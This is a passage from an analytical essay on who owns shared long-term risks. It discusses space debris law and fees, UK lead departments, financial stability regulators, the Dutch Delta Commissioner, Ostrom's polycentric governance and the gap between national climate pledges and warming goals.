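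These values are invented, and the equation treats all objects as if they were alike and shared one orbit. In reality, drag clears the lowest orbits within years but takes centuries higher up, and working satellites can avoid many collisions, so the 10,000 doesn't show how many objects real orbits can hold. The equation also leaves out explosions, such as those of leftover fuel, although ESA finds that break-ups other than collisions are still the main source of debris. Accidental break-ups averaged 9.8 a year over the past two decades.

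The chain reaction is thus mainly a forecast, but ESA's much more detailed simulations support it. They show debris in low orbit increasing through collisions even without further launches. The agency also publishes an index that compares the long-term risk with a level it considers acceptable, based on launch traffic in 2014. In its September summary, ESA (2026) reported that the index had jumped from about 4 to 50 in a year. This probably overstates how much the orbits deteriorated. In its May report, which also covered 2025, ESA still gave a value of 4 but said that improved modelling would follow, so some of the jump may come from the new method.

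### What the treaties require

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets the basic rules. It is reprinted in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space. The appropriate state must authorise and keep supervising any company's operation of a satellite. Under Article VIII, the state that has registered an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. Launching an object does not change who owns it or its component parts.

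By the four-part test, a state comes close to owning the danger from any one of its satellites. It has a duty to supervise the operator, the authority to set licence conditions, and usually the means to check that the operator meets them. It may also have to pay for damage.

The treaty creates nothing similar for the orbits. Article I leaves space free for all states to use, and Article II forbids any state to claim part of it, so no government can close a crowded orbit to the others. Article IX requires states to have "due regard" to each other's interests and to consult beforehand if they expect an activity to cause harmful interference. It does not require them to agree, and it sets no limit on the number of objects in orbit.

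Article VII makes launching states liable for damage. A legal encyclopedia entry, *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, notes that the article leaves unclear how this liability relates to the responsibility in Article VI. The Liability Convention, which entered into force in September 1972 according to UNOOSA, filled in some of the details. Under the text in McGill University's *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object*, a launching state must pay for damage its satellite causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if the state did nothing wrong. If its satellite damages another state's satellite in orbit, the launching state must pay only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault.

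The rules differ because people on the ground have not chosen to take part in spaceflight and can do little to protect themselves, whereas satellite operators have accepted some risk. But the fault rule makes the convention weakest in orbit, where debris accumulates. A company whose satellite has been hit also depends on its government to bring a claim, because claims go from state to state through diplomatic channels, as LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* explains.

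### One claim in half a century

The only claim made under the convention so far concerned damage on the ground, according to Orbital Radar's glossary entry *Liability Convention (1972)*. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear power source, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada made a claim, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Everyone knew whose satellite it was, and Canada did not have to prove fault.

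Responsibility was harder to assign in 2009, when a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, and a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, destroyed each other in a collision in low orbit. Neither government used the convention to seek compensation from the other, if Canada's claim is still the only one made under it. Both satellites had a known launching state, but fault would have been difficult to establish. The international guidelines on removing dead satellites were voluntary, so leaving Cosmos 2251 in orbit did not clearly breach any obligation. Russia could also have argued that only the American satellite was able to move out of the way.

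Fragments of both satellites still pass close to other operators' satellites, and they have their own categories in ESA's statistics on close approaches in 2025. An operator that loses a satellite to one of these fragments would have to show where the fragment came from, and then prove that somebody was at fault in 2009. Operators that only face a higher risk, or use up fuel to avoid the fragments, have little basis for a claim because their satellites haven't been damaged. Yet debris is a shared threat mostly because it adds to everyone's risk.

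### Removing another state's debris

ESA now considers it necessary to remove old debris, because preventing new debris will no longer stop the amount in orbit from growing. The most useful targets would be large objects that could break into many pieces. At the end of 2025 there were 957 rocket stages in low orbit, with a combined mass of about 1,500 tonnes.

A country would need another state's consent to remove that state's rocket stage from orbit. This requirement isn't explicit in the Outer Space Treaty, but it follows from Article VIII, under which the state of registry keeps control of an object and the owner keeps the property, with no exception for objects that have stopped working. States also have a security reason to insist on consent, because a spacecraft that can seize a dead satellite could probably seize a working one.

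Asking for consent is feasible when the object is a rocket stage of known origin. It is impossible for an unidentified fragment, though few people would want to spend a removal mission on a single fragment anyway. The greater difficulty is that no state has to propose a removal or agree to one. A state that pays for a removal makes the orbit safer for everyone, including its competitors, and may be liable if the attempt scatters debris. The state that left the object there can wait for someone else to pay. A state considering a removal therefore faces something close to the volunteer's dilemma, and it also needs consent.

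### Voluntary guidelines and their results

Space agencies have mostly tried to prevent debris through guidelines. In 1993 the American, European, Japanese and Russian agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, which nine others have since joined. Its 2002 guidelines, the model for later standards and national laws, call for operators to avoid releasing debris, prevent explosions and collisions, and clear the most useful orbits when a mission ends. A satellite in low orbit should come down within 25 years of the end of its mission. It is still up to individual nations, operators and manufacturers to apply such measures, according to the September revision of the report by ESA (2026).

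In 2023 ESA shortened the limit to five years for its own projects. It also requires the chance of a collision during those years to be below one in a thousand. The new limit binds nobody else, but ESA reports that several major launching states have tightened their policies too. Article VI already lets governments make a limit compulsory by writing it into the licences they issue to companies.

Many small satellites comply without effort because they fly so low that drag brings them down in time. Objects that would otherwise stay up too long are a better test of compliance. The table shows ESA's figures for these objects and for satellites in geostationary orbit, which operators are supposed to move out of that orbit when their missions end. The ranges show how much results varied over roughly the past decade.

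| Objects whose operators had to act | Tried to clear the orbit | Succeeded, 25-year limit | Succeeded, 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit | 20–85% | 5–85% | 5–65% |
| Rocket stages in low orbit | 50–95% | 45–90% | 30–80% |
| Satellites in geostationary orbit | 85–100% | 70–90% (no time limit) | – |

The share of rocket stages in low orbit that operators steer back to Earth rose from 10 per cent to over 65 per cent in a decade. Heavy satellites do worse. Only 57 per cent of those weighing over a tonne that ended their missions in low orbit since 2020 are set to come down within 25 years.

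Geostationary operators have the best record of following the voluntary rules, possibly because they share one narrow ring, where a dead satellite would soon cause them problems. This suggests that voluntary rules can work when there are few users and they benefit from their own compliance. It is weaker evidence that such rules would work in low orbit, where thousands of satellites cross paths and a dead one may endanger operators its owner has never dealt with.

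Operators can remove a larger share of their satellites on time and still leave more dead ones in orbit if they launch many more. If they launch 100 satellites and 80 per cent leave orbit on time, 20 remain. If they launch 4,000 and 95 per cent leave on time, 200 remain. ESA says that the usual target of 90 per cent will not reduce the amount of debris and that the rate must soon approach 100 per cent.

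### Charging for time in orbit

Governments could also charge operators for each year that a satellite stays in orbit, much as some charge farmers for pumping groundwater. Suppose a dead satellite will stay up for 25 years and costs operators a combined $100,000 a year in added risk and evasive manoeuvres. Bringing it down now would cost its operator $1 million. Ignoring interest, removal is worthwhile for the operators as a group because it avoids $2.5 million in costs.

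If the operator has a tenth of the satellites in that orbit and bears a tenth of the damage, it loses only $250,000 by leaving the dead satellite there, so it has no financial reason to remove it. With a fee of $100,000 a year, it would owe $2.5 million over the period, and removal would be cheaper. An operator with half of the satellites would bear $1.25 million of the damage and would remove the satellite even without a fee. This may be one reason constellations do fairly well in ESA's figures. They tend to use low orbits that clear naturally, and almost 90 per cent of their satellites meet the 25-year limit without intervention.

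The fee has an advantage over a fixed deadline because operators save money by removing satellites sooner, even before the deadline. But a government that considers only its own operators will tend to set the fee too low, because the damage from one more satellite depends on how many others are in the same orbit. Companies may also move to whichever country charges least. Governments would have to agree on a common rate, or at least a minimum, and on how to use the money. They could spend it on removing old debris, for which no current operator is to blame.

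### The sum of permitted risks

Orbits arguably don't need an owner if every state supervises its own satellites strictly enough. If each satellite came down promptly and none exploded, there would be little new debris. This is a serious argument for stricter licensing, which would probably do more good in the near future than a new international body without powers.

A rule that limits the risk from each object keeps the total risk low only if someone tightens it as the number of objects grows. For example, a widely used standard allows each returning object at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a casualty on the ground. About 1,200 intact objects came down in 2025. If that many fell back uncontrolled every year, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. With ten times as many objects, it would be more than one a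 year, even though every operator was still following the rule. ESA began to report this combined risk in 2026, but it has no power to cap it.

A state can show that it has licensed and registered all its satellites, yet it has no duty to ask how many satellites the orbit can take. The UN's space committee negotiates guidelines, the inter-agency committee exchanges technical knowledge, and ESA measures the results. None of them can refuse a launch on the grounds that other countries have already launched too much. The agreement on the Genevese aquifer, by contrast, caps what each side may pump.

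Identifying who made each object therefore establishes who should supervise it, but not who must keep the total number of objects within safe limits. It helps even less with the debris already in orbit, much of which comes from satellites and rockets that broke no binding rule when they were launched. Stricter licences for new satellites and rockets will not remove that debris.

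## Does naming one responsible body solve the problem?

Naming one body to be responsible for a threat seems to matter less than the powers and money that body gets. Giving one body the task is the obvious remedy if nobody has to keep the number of objects in orbit within safe limits. Campaigners propose the same for antimicrobial resistance when they call for a dedicated minister. Governments have tried versions of this remedy for civil emergencies, finance and flooding.

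### The case for a single owner

A body with sole responsibility cannot wait for another to act. It gets all the credit if it succeeds, so it has more reason to take on a costly task, and it has a harder time blaming others if it fails. It can also move money to wherever it does the most good, which the boards overseeing the UK's resistance plan cannot easily do. Finally, it has to consider the total effect of many separate activities. A body responsible for an orbit would have to track the total number of satellites, because the orbit can fill up even when every satellite meets its licence conditions.

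The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) offers practical support for this view. Auditors in Wales complained in 2012 of too many emergency planning groups and unclear accountability, and the inquiry found that their criticism still held in 2020. Northern Ireland also had many groups, but its Chief Medical Officer, Sir Michael McBride, told the inquiry that the people working in the system knew how the groups fitted together. The inquiry still preferred a simple structure, because with so many groups it may be impossible to find out who is responsible for getting the work done.

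Northern Ireland also had a central office, the Executive Office, with the main responsibility for emergency policy, but that office could not direct any other department. By the four-part test, it had a duty without the authority to carry it out.

### How the UK's lead departments work

The Cabinet Office chooses a lead department for each serious emergency the UK government foresees, according to the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*. The Cabinet Office usually picks the department that already makes policy in the field, so the Treasury leads on disruption to financial services. The lead department looks out for new risks, assesses them, tries to prevent them, and plans the response and recovery. Its senior civil servant answers to the minister, who answers to Parliament.

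But the lead department shares responsibility with others. It has to identify the other departments it needs, agree with them who does what, and coordinate the work. Under the 2023 guidance, the environment department led the response to a major flood in England and the housing department led the recovery. A severe storm had separate leads for its effects on health, transport, energy, buildings and telecommunications.

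The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) examined how this worked in practice. Witnesses liked the principle as the simplest way to allocate responsibility, but said that almost every risk involves several departments and that these tended to plan in isolation. Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, gave the example of the education ministry, which had no pandemic policy of its own. The health department led on pandemics but did not run the schools.

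A unit in the Cabinet Office, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, refereed disputes between departments, but it could not compel them to plan together or audit their plans. Its director described the approach as "carrot rather than stick". In July 2019, a few months before the pandemic, the government had also suspended the ministerial subcommittee that dealt with such risks. A lead department therefore had a duty to prepare and some means of doing so, but it had no authority outside its own field, and nobody systematically checked its work.

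A lead department also can't prepare for a risk that nobody has thought of. The UK's public risk registers did not mention volcanoes before Eyjafjallajökull erupted in Iceland in 2010. In April that year, the ash led authorities to close 300 airports in 12 European countries. The transport and foreign ministries took the lead, but one of the committee's witnesses said nobody had prepared for the emergency.

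### The dispute over a chief risk officer

The Lords committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, audit the country's preparedness and publish independent analysis. It would sit outside the departments, which would remain responsible for their own risks.

The committee doubted that a dedicated minister or agency would do better. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, had told it that a resilience minister would be severely underfunded and would lack the rank to make the Chancellor and the Prime Minister spend more on "something that is not happening". A dedicated minister for antimicrobial resistance might face the same difficulty.

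A month after the report appeared, two senior civil servants appeared before the Public Accounts Committee and argued against appointing a chief risk officer, Civil Service World reported. Alex Chisholm of the Cabinet Office feared that the post would blur accountability and that officials might come to see risk as "somebody else's problem". He added that banks have chief risk officers but face mostly financial risks, whereas the government had listed about 130 types of serious risk. Sir Chris Wormald of the health department doubted that anyone could do the job. The committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, saw "real institutional resistance" and noted that the government already had a chief medical officer and a chief scientific officer.

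Chisholm's objection applies strongly to an officer who takes over the departments' risks, but less so to the Lords' proposal, under which the officer would inspect the plans and leave the departments to carry them out. The departments would stay responsible, just as a company's directors remain responsible for its accounts when an auditor checks them. Letwin's point about money is harder to answer, because an auditor can expose an unfunded plan but cannot pay for it. The Lords committee tried to address this by recommending a spending target for resilience, based on the new office's advice.

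### Why the government kept the model

The Covid-19 Inquiry went further than the Lords. In July 2024 it called on the government to abolish the lead department model for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect many parts of society at once. The Cabinet Office would instead take charge of preparing for them, monitor other departments, help them correct problems and take unresolved ones to a committee of ministers (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *About this module*).

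The inquiry's main reason was that a single department has limited ability to direct policy across government, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024). Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that too much was asked of the health department early in the pandemic.

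Ministers rejected abolition in January 2025. They agreed that the Cabinet Office should have a larger role, but alongside the lead departments, as Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* reports. In a progress update that July, the UK Government (2025) argued that lead departments have the expertise, resources and working relationships with their sectors, and that duplicating these at the centre would create confusion. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the system operator to restore supply, other departments would deal with the effects on hospitals or schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate.

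The Cabinet Office now shares the lead on every whole-system risk with the relevant department. Its internal plans indicate when it should take over the response. Joint leadership deals with part of the inquiry's complaint, since somebody at the centre now has a duty to look across departments. But if a jointly led plan fails, each lead can blame the other. The boards they co-chair can refer problems to a ministerial committee, which decides collectively.

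The model was still in use in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). By then, the Cabinet Office had piloted reviews of preparedness by outside experts. These resemble part of what the Lords wanted, but the Cabinet Office runs the programme itself. It had also held the country's largest-ever pandemic exercise and planned to report on it in winter 2026. Until that report is published, there is little public evidence on whether joint leadership works better than what it replaced.

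### What the Chronic Risks Analysis added

The government designed lead departments for emergencies. In 2021 its main risk assessment covered events that might happen within two years, and now it looks two to five years ahead. This arrangement suits floods and terrorist attacks better than slow threats. Harm that grows by 7 per cent a year is only 40 per cent greater after five years, but more than seven times as great after thirty.

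In July 2025 the UK government therefore published its first separate assessment of medium- and long-term risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It lists 26 risks, including antimicrobial resistance, climate change, demographic change and AI, and fully assesses 25 of them. The assessment of end-to-end encryption is still under review. For each risk, the analysts summarised current evidence and used workshops and scenarios to explore how it might develop. They then mapped which risks were likely to make others worse. They did not rely on the usual scores for likelihood and impact, which they considered less suitable for threats that are systemic and already under way.

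The analysis also includes a planning exercise for organisations. Participants pick several chronic risks, imagine how they might combine, and trace the consequences from one year to twenty or more years ahead. They then choose their three most important responses. A hospital trust could use the exercise to discover that it depends on both a scarce antibiotic and a fragile supply chain.

The stated purposes of the analysis are to build shared understanding, inform businesses and other organisations, and encourage discussion and prevention. Assigning owners is not among them, and the mitigations it describes are examples that "may not represent current government policy". By contrast, the Cabinet Office says that a lead department owns each risk in the main assessment.

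In its resilience plan of the same month, the UK Government (2025) says it tends to handle chronic risks through changes in policy and strategy rather than emergency planning. This is reasonable, because emergency planning can't address a gradual change such as an ageing population. Departments' ordinary mandates also cover parts of most chronic risks. But when several departments share a risk, the analysis does not require anyone to act or to report on the whole risk. It may improve the information an owner would need and make neglect harder to excuse.

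### Three guardians of the financial system

Before 2008, financial regulators mostly examined firms one at a time. That approach can miss the danger when firms all do the same sensible thing. Suppose ten banks each have assets of £100 and debts of £95. If one sells assets to reduce its debts, the price hardly moves. If all ten sell and the price falls by 6 per cent, each has assets worth £94 and can no longer cover its debts. After the crisis, governments created bodies to watch the system as a whole, but gave them very different powers.

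| | US Financial Stability Oversight Council | European Systemic Risk Board | Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads it | The Treasury Secretary | The president of the European Central Bank | The governor of the Bank of England |
| Binding powers | Can place a large non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision | None | Sets an extra capital requirement for banks; can order regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on risky mortgages |
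| Other powers | Recommendations to regulators | Warnings, and recommendations that the recipient must follow or explain why not | Recommendations, which the two main financial regulators must follow or explain why not |

The American Council brings together the heads of the existing regulators, who keep their separate mandates. In 2013 and 2014 it placed AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife under Federal Reserve supervision. MetLife challenged the decision in court and won in 2016. GE Capital sold most of its businesses and the Council released it the same year, which suggests the power could change a company's behaviour. The Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, leaving none of the four under this form of supervision.

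The Council had some influence on money market funds, which investors treat almost like bank accounts. When the securities regulator could not agree on reforms in 2012, the Council proposed its own, and the regulator adopted new rules in 2014. But in March 2020 investors again rushed to withdraw their money, and the Federal Reserve had to step in.

The European Board can apply pressure only by giving advice. In 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets, and in 2019 it sent six of them formal recommendations on the same subject. Some of the six had taken measures in the meantime, but the Board judged them insufficient. Governments can find it awkward to explain why they haven't acted, but this is often easier than making mortgages harder to get.

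The British Committee has the strongest powers. It sets a capital buffer that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. In March 2020 it cut this requirement from 1 per cent of banks' risk-weighted assets to zero so that they could keep lending. Banks did keep lending, but the government was guaranteeing many loans at the same time, so the effect of the cut is hard to isolate. It is also hard to show who prevented a crisis when none occurs.

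Even a strong owner may see a threat develop just outside its mandate, as the Committee did in September 2022. British pension schemes had borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds. When bond prices fell sharply, the schemes had to sell, which pushed prices down further, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. The Committee had examined this kind of risk in 2018, but it could not give orders to the Pensions Regulator, which supervised the schemes, or to the authorities in Ireland and Luxembourg, where many of the funds they used were based.

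### The Dutch Delta Commissioner

Flooding killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953. Since 2012, the Delta Act has required the government to have a Delta Commissioner, who draws up a yearly programme for flood protection and freshwater supply. The commissioner consults provinces, municipalities and water boards, monitors their work and reports on progress. The responsible minister sends the programme to parliament with the national budget each September, so even a minister who would rather postpone the subject has to deal with it every year, whether or not there has been a flood.

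The Act also created a Delta Fund, which has paid out about €1 billion in a typical year. Parliament still approves the budget, but the fund lets planners commit money to dikes that take many years to build, which at least partly answers Letwin's objection. The water boards, which are elected and raise their own taxes, maintain most of the dikes and share the cost of strengthening them.

One clear result is the set of Dutch flood standards that became law in 2017. By 2050, nobody living behind the main defences should face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying in a flood in any year. The standards are stricter where a flood could kill many people or cause great economic damage, so they take account of total harm, unlike the usual limit on the risk from a returning satellite. It is still uncertain whether the Netherlands will strengthen all its dikes in time.

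By the four-part test, the commissioner does not own the flood threat, because the minister decides on policy and the commissioner cannot order a municipality to stop building on low-lying land. The commissioner can warn against it, and did in 2021. That summer, rivers flooded parts of Limburg, and some of the worst damage was along small tributaries, where the standards for the main dikes did not apply. The Dutch also cannot stop the sea from rising, because most of the emissions that cause it come from other countries.

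The programme started under good conditions. The water boards go back to the Middle Ages, people remember the 1953 flood, and nobody profits from a broken dike. Appointing a groundwater commissioner would be much harder where farmers depend on overpumping.

### What the stronger arrangements had

The British Committee can give binding orders to other regulators, and the Delta Commissioner has a protected fund to plan with and a fixed date in parliament's calendar. The UK's lead departments had neither authority over other departments nor dedicated money for the shared parts of a risk. The European Board has a clear mandate and good information, but it depends on governments to act. A duty to coordinate seems to achieve little unless the coordinator can withhold something the others need or force them to explain themselves in public.

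The narrowness of the task probably helps too. Banks' capital and the height of dikes are measurable, and most of the people who control them are within one country's jurisdiction. This makes it easier to give one body real power and to judge how it uses it. Limiting antimicrobial resistance requires action from doctors, farmers, drug companies and sewage works, so a body with equivalent powers would have to be far larger. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments may give strong powers only where they already agree on the goal.

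### The costs of concentration

When one body makes the plan, its mistakes affect everyone. The UK based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza, then faced a coronavirus. A second body with different assumptions might have noticed the gap. If three bodies each independently have an 80 per cent chance of spotting an error, there is an over 99 per cent chance that at least one will spot it. That benefit disappears if all three learned the same assumptions from the same experts.

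A single owner is also easier to lobby. An industry can concentrate its effort on one regulator instead of having to win over five, or at least the most troublesome of them. The owner may even share the industry's interests, as the Dutch economics ministry did when gas extraction was causing earthquakes in Groningen. Publishing the owner's advice and letting another body audit it would reduce this danger, but would make the structure more complicated.

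Chisholm's worry that others will stop caring applies to any named owner. Suppose five departments each put 10 units of effort into countering a shared threat. The government then names one as the lead, which raises its effort to 35. If the other four each cut back to 3, total effort falls from 50 to 47. The Dutch have some protection against this because the water boards kept their legal duties and their own taxes when the commissioner was appointed. Each board is still responsible for its own dikes and cannot leave them to the commissioner.

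## Can many overlapping authorities manage without a single owner?

Dutch flood protection combines a central commissioner with largely independent water boards. Supporters of polycentric governance go further and doubt that a shared problem needs one body in charge. In polycentric governance, many formally independent bodies make decisions while taking account of one another. Its supporters developed the idea in work on American cities and Californian groundwater basins, then applied it to climate change, where the results are much weaker.

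### The quarrel over metropolitan government

In the mid-twentieth century, many American metropolitan areas had no single government covering the whole area. Cities, counties, special districts, and state and federal agencies each ran part of the region. Critics called this a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to merge the pieces into larger units. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) asked whether the pattern was as chaotic as it looked. They mention "Gargantua" as one name for the critics' ideal, a region with a single dominant centre.

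They described a polycentric system as one with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". In their view, whether the centres also worked together had to be checked in each case. Centres might compete while taking account of one another, sign contracts, cooperate, or bring their conflicts to a central body. The theory therefore allowed for courts and higher governments from the start.

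In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and colleagues tested the case for merging police forces. Ostrom (2010) recalls in *Beyond Markets and States*, a revised version of her Nobel lecture, that they never found a large, centralised department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few producers supplied crime laboratories and radio communication. A region could therefore do well with many small patrol forces and one large laboratory.

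This is good evidence against merging everything, but policing suits small units unusually well because residents notice bad policing and can complain to the town hall or move to the next town. Nobody can move away from a worldwide rise in antibiotic resistance, and few people would know which authority to complain to.

### Local knowledge, experiments and trust

Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied the same reasoning to greenhouse gases. Many emissions come from decisions by households, firms and cities, which know their own buildings and traffic better than a distant authority does. They also get part of the benefit of cutting emissions, since insulation lowers heating bills and less traffic means cleaner air. A city may therefore act even if no other does, which makes the problem less like a regulatory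 commons, where each agency leaves a shared harm for the others to address.

These local benefits give a city reason to adopt only some of the measures that would help the world. Suppose a measure costs a city 10 and saves it 12 in energy bills. The city has good reason to adopt it. A second measure also costs 10 but saves the city only 3, while sparing the rest of the world damage worth 40. The city would lose 7 on this measure, so it has no financial reason to adopt it, although the world as a whole would gain.

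Many centres can also try different policies and copy what works. Oberlin College in Ohio gave students feedback on their energy use, along with education and incentives, and electricity use in its dormitories fell by 32 per cent. In 2005, 18 large cities sent representatives to London, where mayors looked at the results of the city's congestion charge.

Such learning depends on good measurement and quick results. Ostrom's figure for London, a 20 per cent fall in carbon dioxide between 2003 and 2006, comes from a Wikipedia article that also credits better vehicle technology. Other cities can't tell from this how much of the fall the congestion charge caused. If a policy's effects take 20 years to appear, each generation of officials can run and learn from roughly one experiment.

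Trust is central to Elinor Ostrom's account. People will give something up now for a shared benefit later if they believe most others are doing the same, which is easier to judge when they can meet and build reputations. Laboratory experiments support this account. Anonymous participants who couldn't communicate took too much from a shared resource, but letting them talk reduced the overuse, even though nobody could enforce what they agreed.

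### When duplication makes a system reliable

Another argument for overlap is that one centre can step in when another fails. Martin Landau made this case in a 1969 article in the *Public Administration Review*. He recalled a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder, but the pilot landed safely by compensating with other features of the aircraft. An airliner is "a very redundant system", Landau wrote, and this makes it both reliable and adaptable. He thought reformers were too quick to treat duplication in government as waste.

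Duplication helps most when any one agency can do the whole job, such as warning of a resistant bacterium. Keeping the bacterium out of hospitals, rivers and farms requires several agencies to succeed at once. If three agencies each have a 90 per cent chance of doing their part and their failures are independent, the chance that all three succeed is only 73 per cent.

Agencies may do less when they have a backup, just as they may when another body takes the lead. If a sole inspector catches 90 per cent of dangerous faults and two inspectors who rely on each other catch 60 per cent each, the two together catch 84 per cent, fewer than the sole inspector. The pair does better only if each still catches more than about 68 per cent.

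### The groundwater basins near Los Angeles

Elinor Ostrom's first major case, the subject of her 1965 doctoral thesis, was groundwater under the coastal plain of Los Angeles County. City utilities, private water companies and oil companies all pumped from wells in two neighbouring basins there, the West Basin and the Central Basin. For years they took out more water than seeped in, so the water table near the coast dropped below sea level and salt water moved inland.

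In 1945 some users of the West Basin sued the rest, asking the court to determine everyone's rights. State engineers investigated how much each user had pumped and how much the basin could supply, which gave the two sides a common set of facts. The users also formed a private water association that met monthly. Elinor Ostrom observed that the same people behaved very differently at these meetings, in court and before the legislature.

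The users negotiated a settlement that reduced pumping roughly in proportion to past use. It would take effect only once the holders of most of the pumping rights had signed, so nobody risked cutting back alone. An interim agreement began in 1955, and the court made the limits binding in 1961. The state's water department served as "watermaster", recording what each party pumped and publishing the results every year. Any user could see whether a neighbour was cheating and go back to court.

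Because limits alone could not restore the basins, the users turned to the legislature and then to the voters, who in 1959 approved a replenishment district covering both basins. The district charges users for each unit of groundwater they pump and spends the money on water to refill the aquifers. Along the coast, the county injects fresh water through a line of wells to hold back seawater. The users of the Central Basin copied the approach and had their own court judgment by 1965, less than four years after their lawsuit began, compared with 16 years for the West Basin.

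Water levels recovered from their lowest points and seawater largely stopped advancing, although some salt water remains trapped inland of the barrier. The users did much of this themselves, but they needed help from the courts and the state. The court could bind users who refused to sign. State law allowed a district to levy charges, and state officials provided trusted measurements. The solution also relied partly on outside water, which the region could buy from the Colorado River and northern California to replace what it no longer pumped.

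No single body in the basins met all four conditions for an owner, but together they did. The court had authority over the pumpers, and the district had a duty to replenish the aquifers, the money to do it and an elected board that answered to voters. Total permitted pumping still exceeds natural recharge, so the arrangement works only because the district keeps making up the difference.

### The conditions for success

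The basins might have been a lucky exception, so Elinor Ostrom and colleagues screened over 500 case studies and found enough consistent detail to compare 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of coastal fishers. Of 25 irrigation systems managed by farmers, 18 (72 per cent) performed well. *Beyond Markets and States* reports that 40 per cent of 12 government-run systems did, but it also gives the number as seven, which would be 58 per cent. If seven is correct, the farmers' advantage is small for a sample of this size.

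Ostrom hoped to identify the specific rules behind success, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The cases included 27 kinds of rule on who may use a resource and 112 on what users may take. She settled for broader regularities that long-lived arrangements shared and failed ones lacked, and called them "design principles". The table compares these principles with the Los Angeles basins and with harms that are global, slow or hard to see.

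| Design principle | Los Angeles basins | Global, slow or invisible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The court listed the holders of pumping rights | Fails for global harms: nobody can shut a country out of the atmosphere |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Users pay for each unit they pump | Often fails: those who cause the harm may suffer least |
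| Users help make the rules | Pumpers negotiated the limits | Fails for slow harms: future victims cannot take part |
| Monitoring of users and the resource by people who answer to the users | The watermaster published everyone's pumping | Fails for invisible harms until someone finds a way to measure them |
| Penalties that start low and rise with repeated violations | The court could enforce its limits | Weak: a state can leave an agreement |
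| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Only partly: the first lawsuit lasted 16 years | Weak: states must usually consent to a ruling |
| Government recognises the users' right to make rules | State law and the courts upheld the settlement | States can make agreements, but no government above them enforces the terms |
| Several layers of organisation for resources that are part of a larger system | Users, district, county and state each had a role | The top layer is missing or can only advise |

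A review by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás covered more than 100 studies of Ostrom's principles, and two-thirds of the studies supported her account. Ostrom thought some of the dissenting studies had read the principles too rigidly. This may be fair, but a looser reading also makes the principles harder to refute. An arrangement can survive without meeting every principle in full, as in Los Angeles. For global harms, however, several principles fail at once, including those that restrain outsiders and cheats.

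### Do national climate pledges add up?

Governments have already tried something close to polycentric governance on a global scale. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, they share a goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C while aiming for 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own pledge and is supposed to submit a new one every five years. According to UN News (2025), only 60 parties, fewer than a third, had submitted pledges for the latest round by the end of September 2025. The share has since risen to about two-thirds.

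The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the goal every year. The table uses UNEP's October 2026 report, as covered by Carbon Brief (2026) and by Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints UNEP's summary. All cuts are relative to 2025 emissions, which were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases.

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
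|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100, after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C | 18% | 45% |

A government could meet a weak climate pledge and report success while the world missed its goal. Even if every country met its pledge, the world would make at most a third of the emissions cut needed by 2035 for the 1.5°C path, and emissions that year would still be 16 billion tonnes too high. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that fully meeting the pledges, followed by similar efforts, would lead to about 2.6°C of warming, and current policies to 2.8°C by 2100.

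### Unequal power and free riding

The authorities in this system are far from equal. G20 members, excluding the African Union, produce 76 per cent of global emissions. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. In 2010 Elinor Ostrom was encouraged that the mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged to cut emissions. But the cities could not keep their country in the agreement, and its exit affected everyone else.

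Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Not all of the 124 are free riders, which benefit from others' efforts without contributing a fair share. Some are poor countries that started from very low emissions, and governments disagree about what a fair share is. Ostrom considered that debate legitimate, but she also called free riding a major problem.

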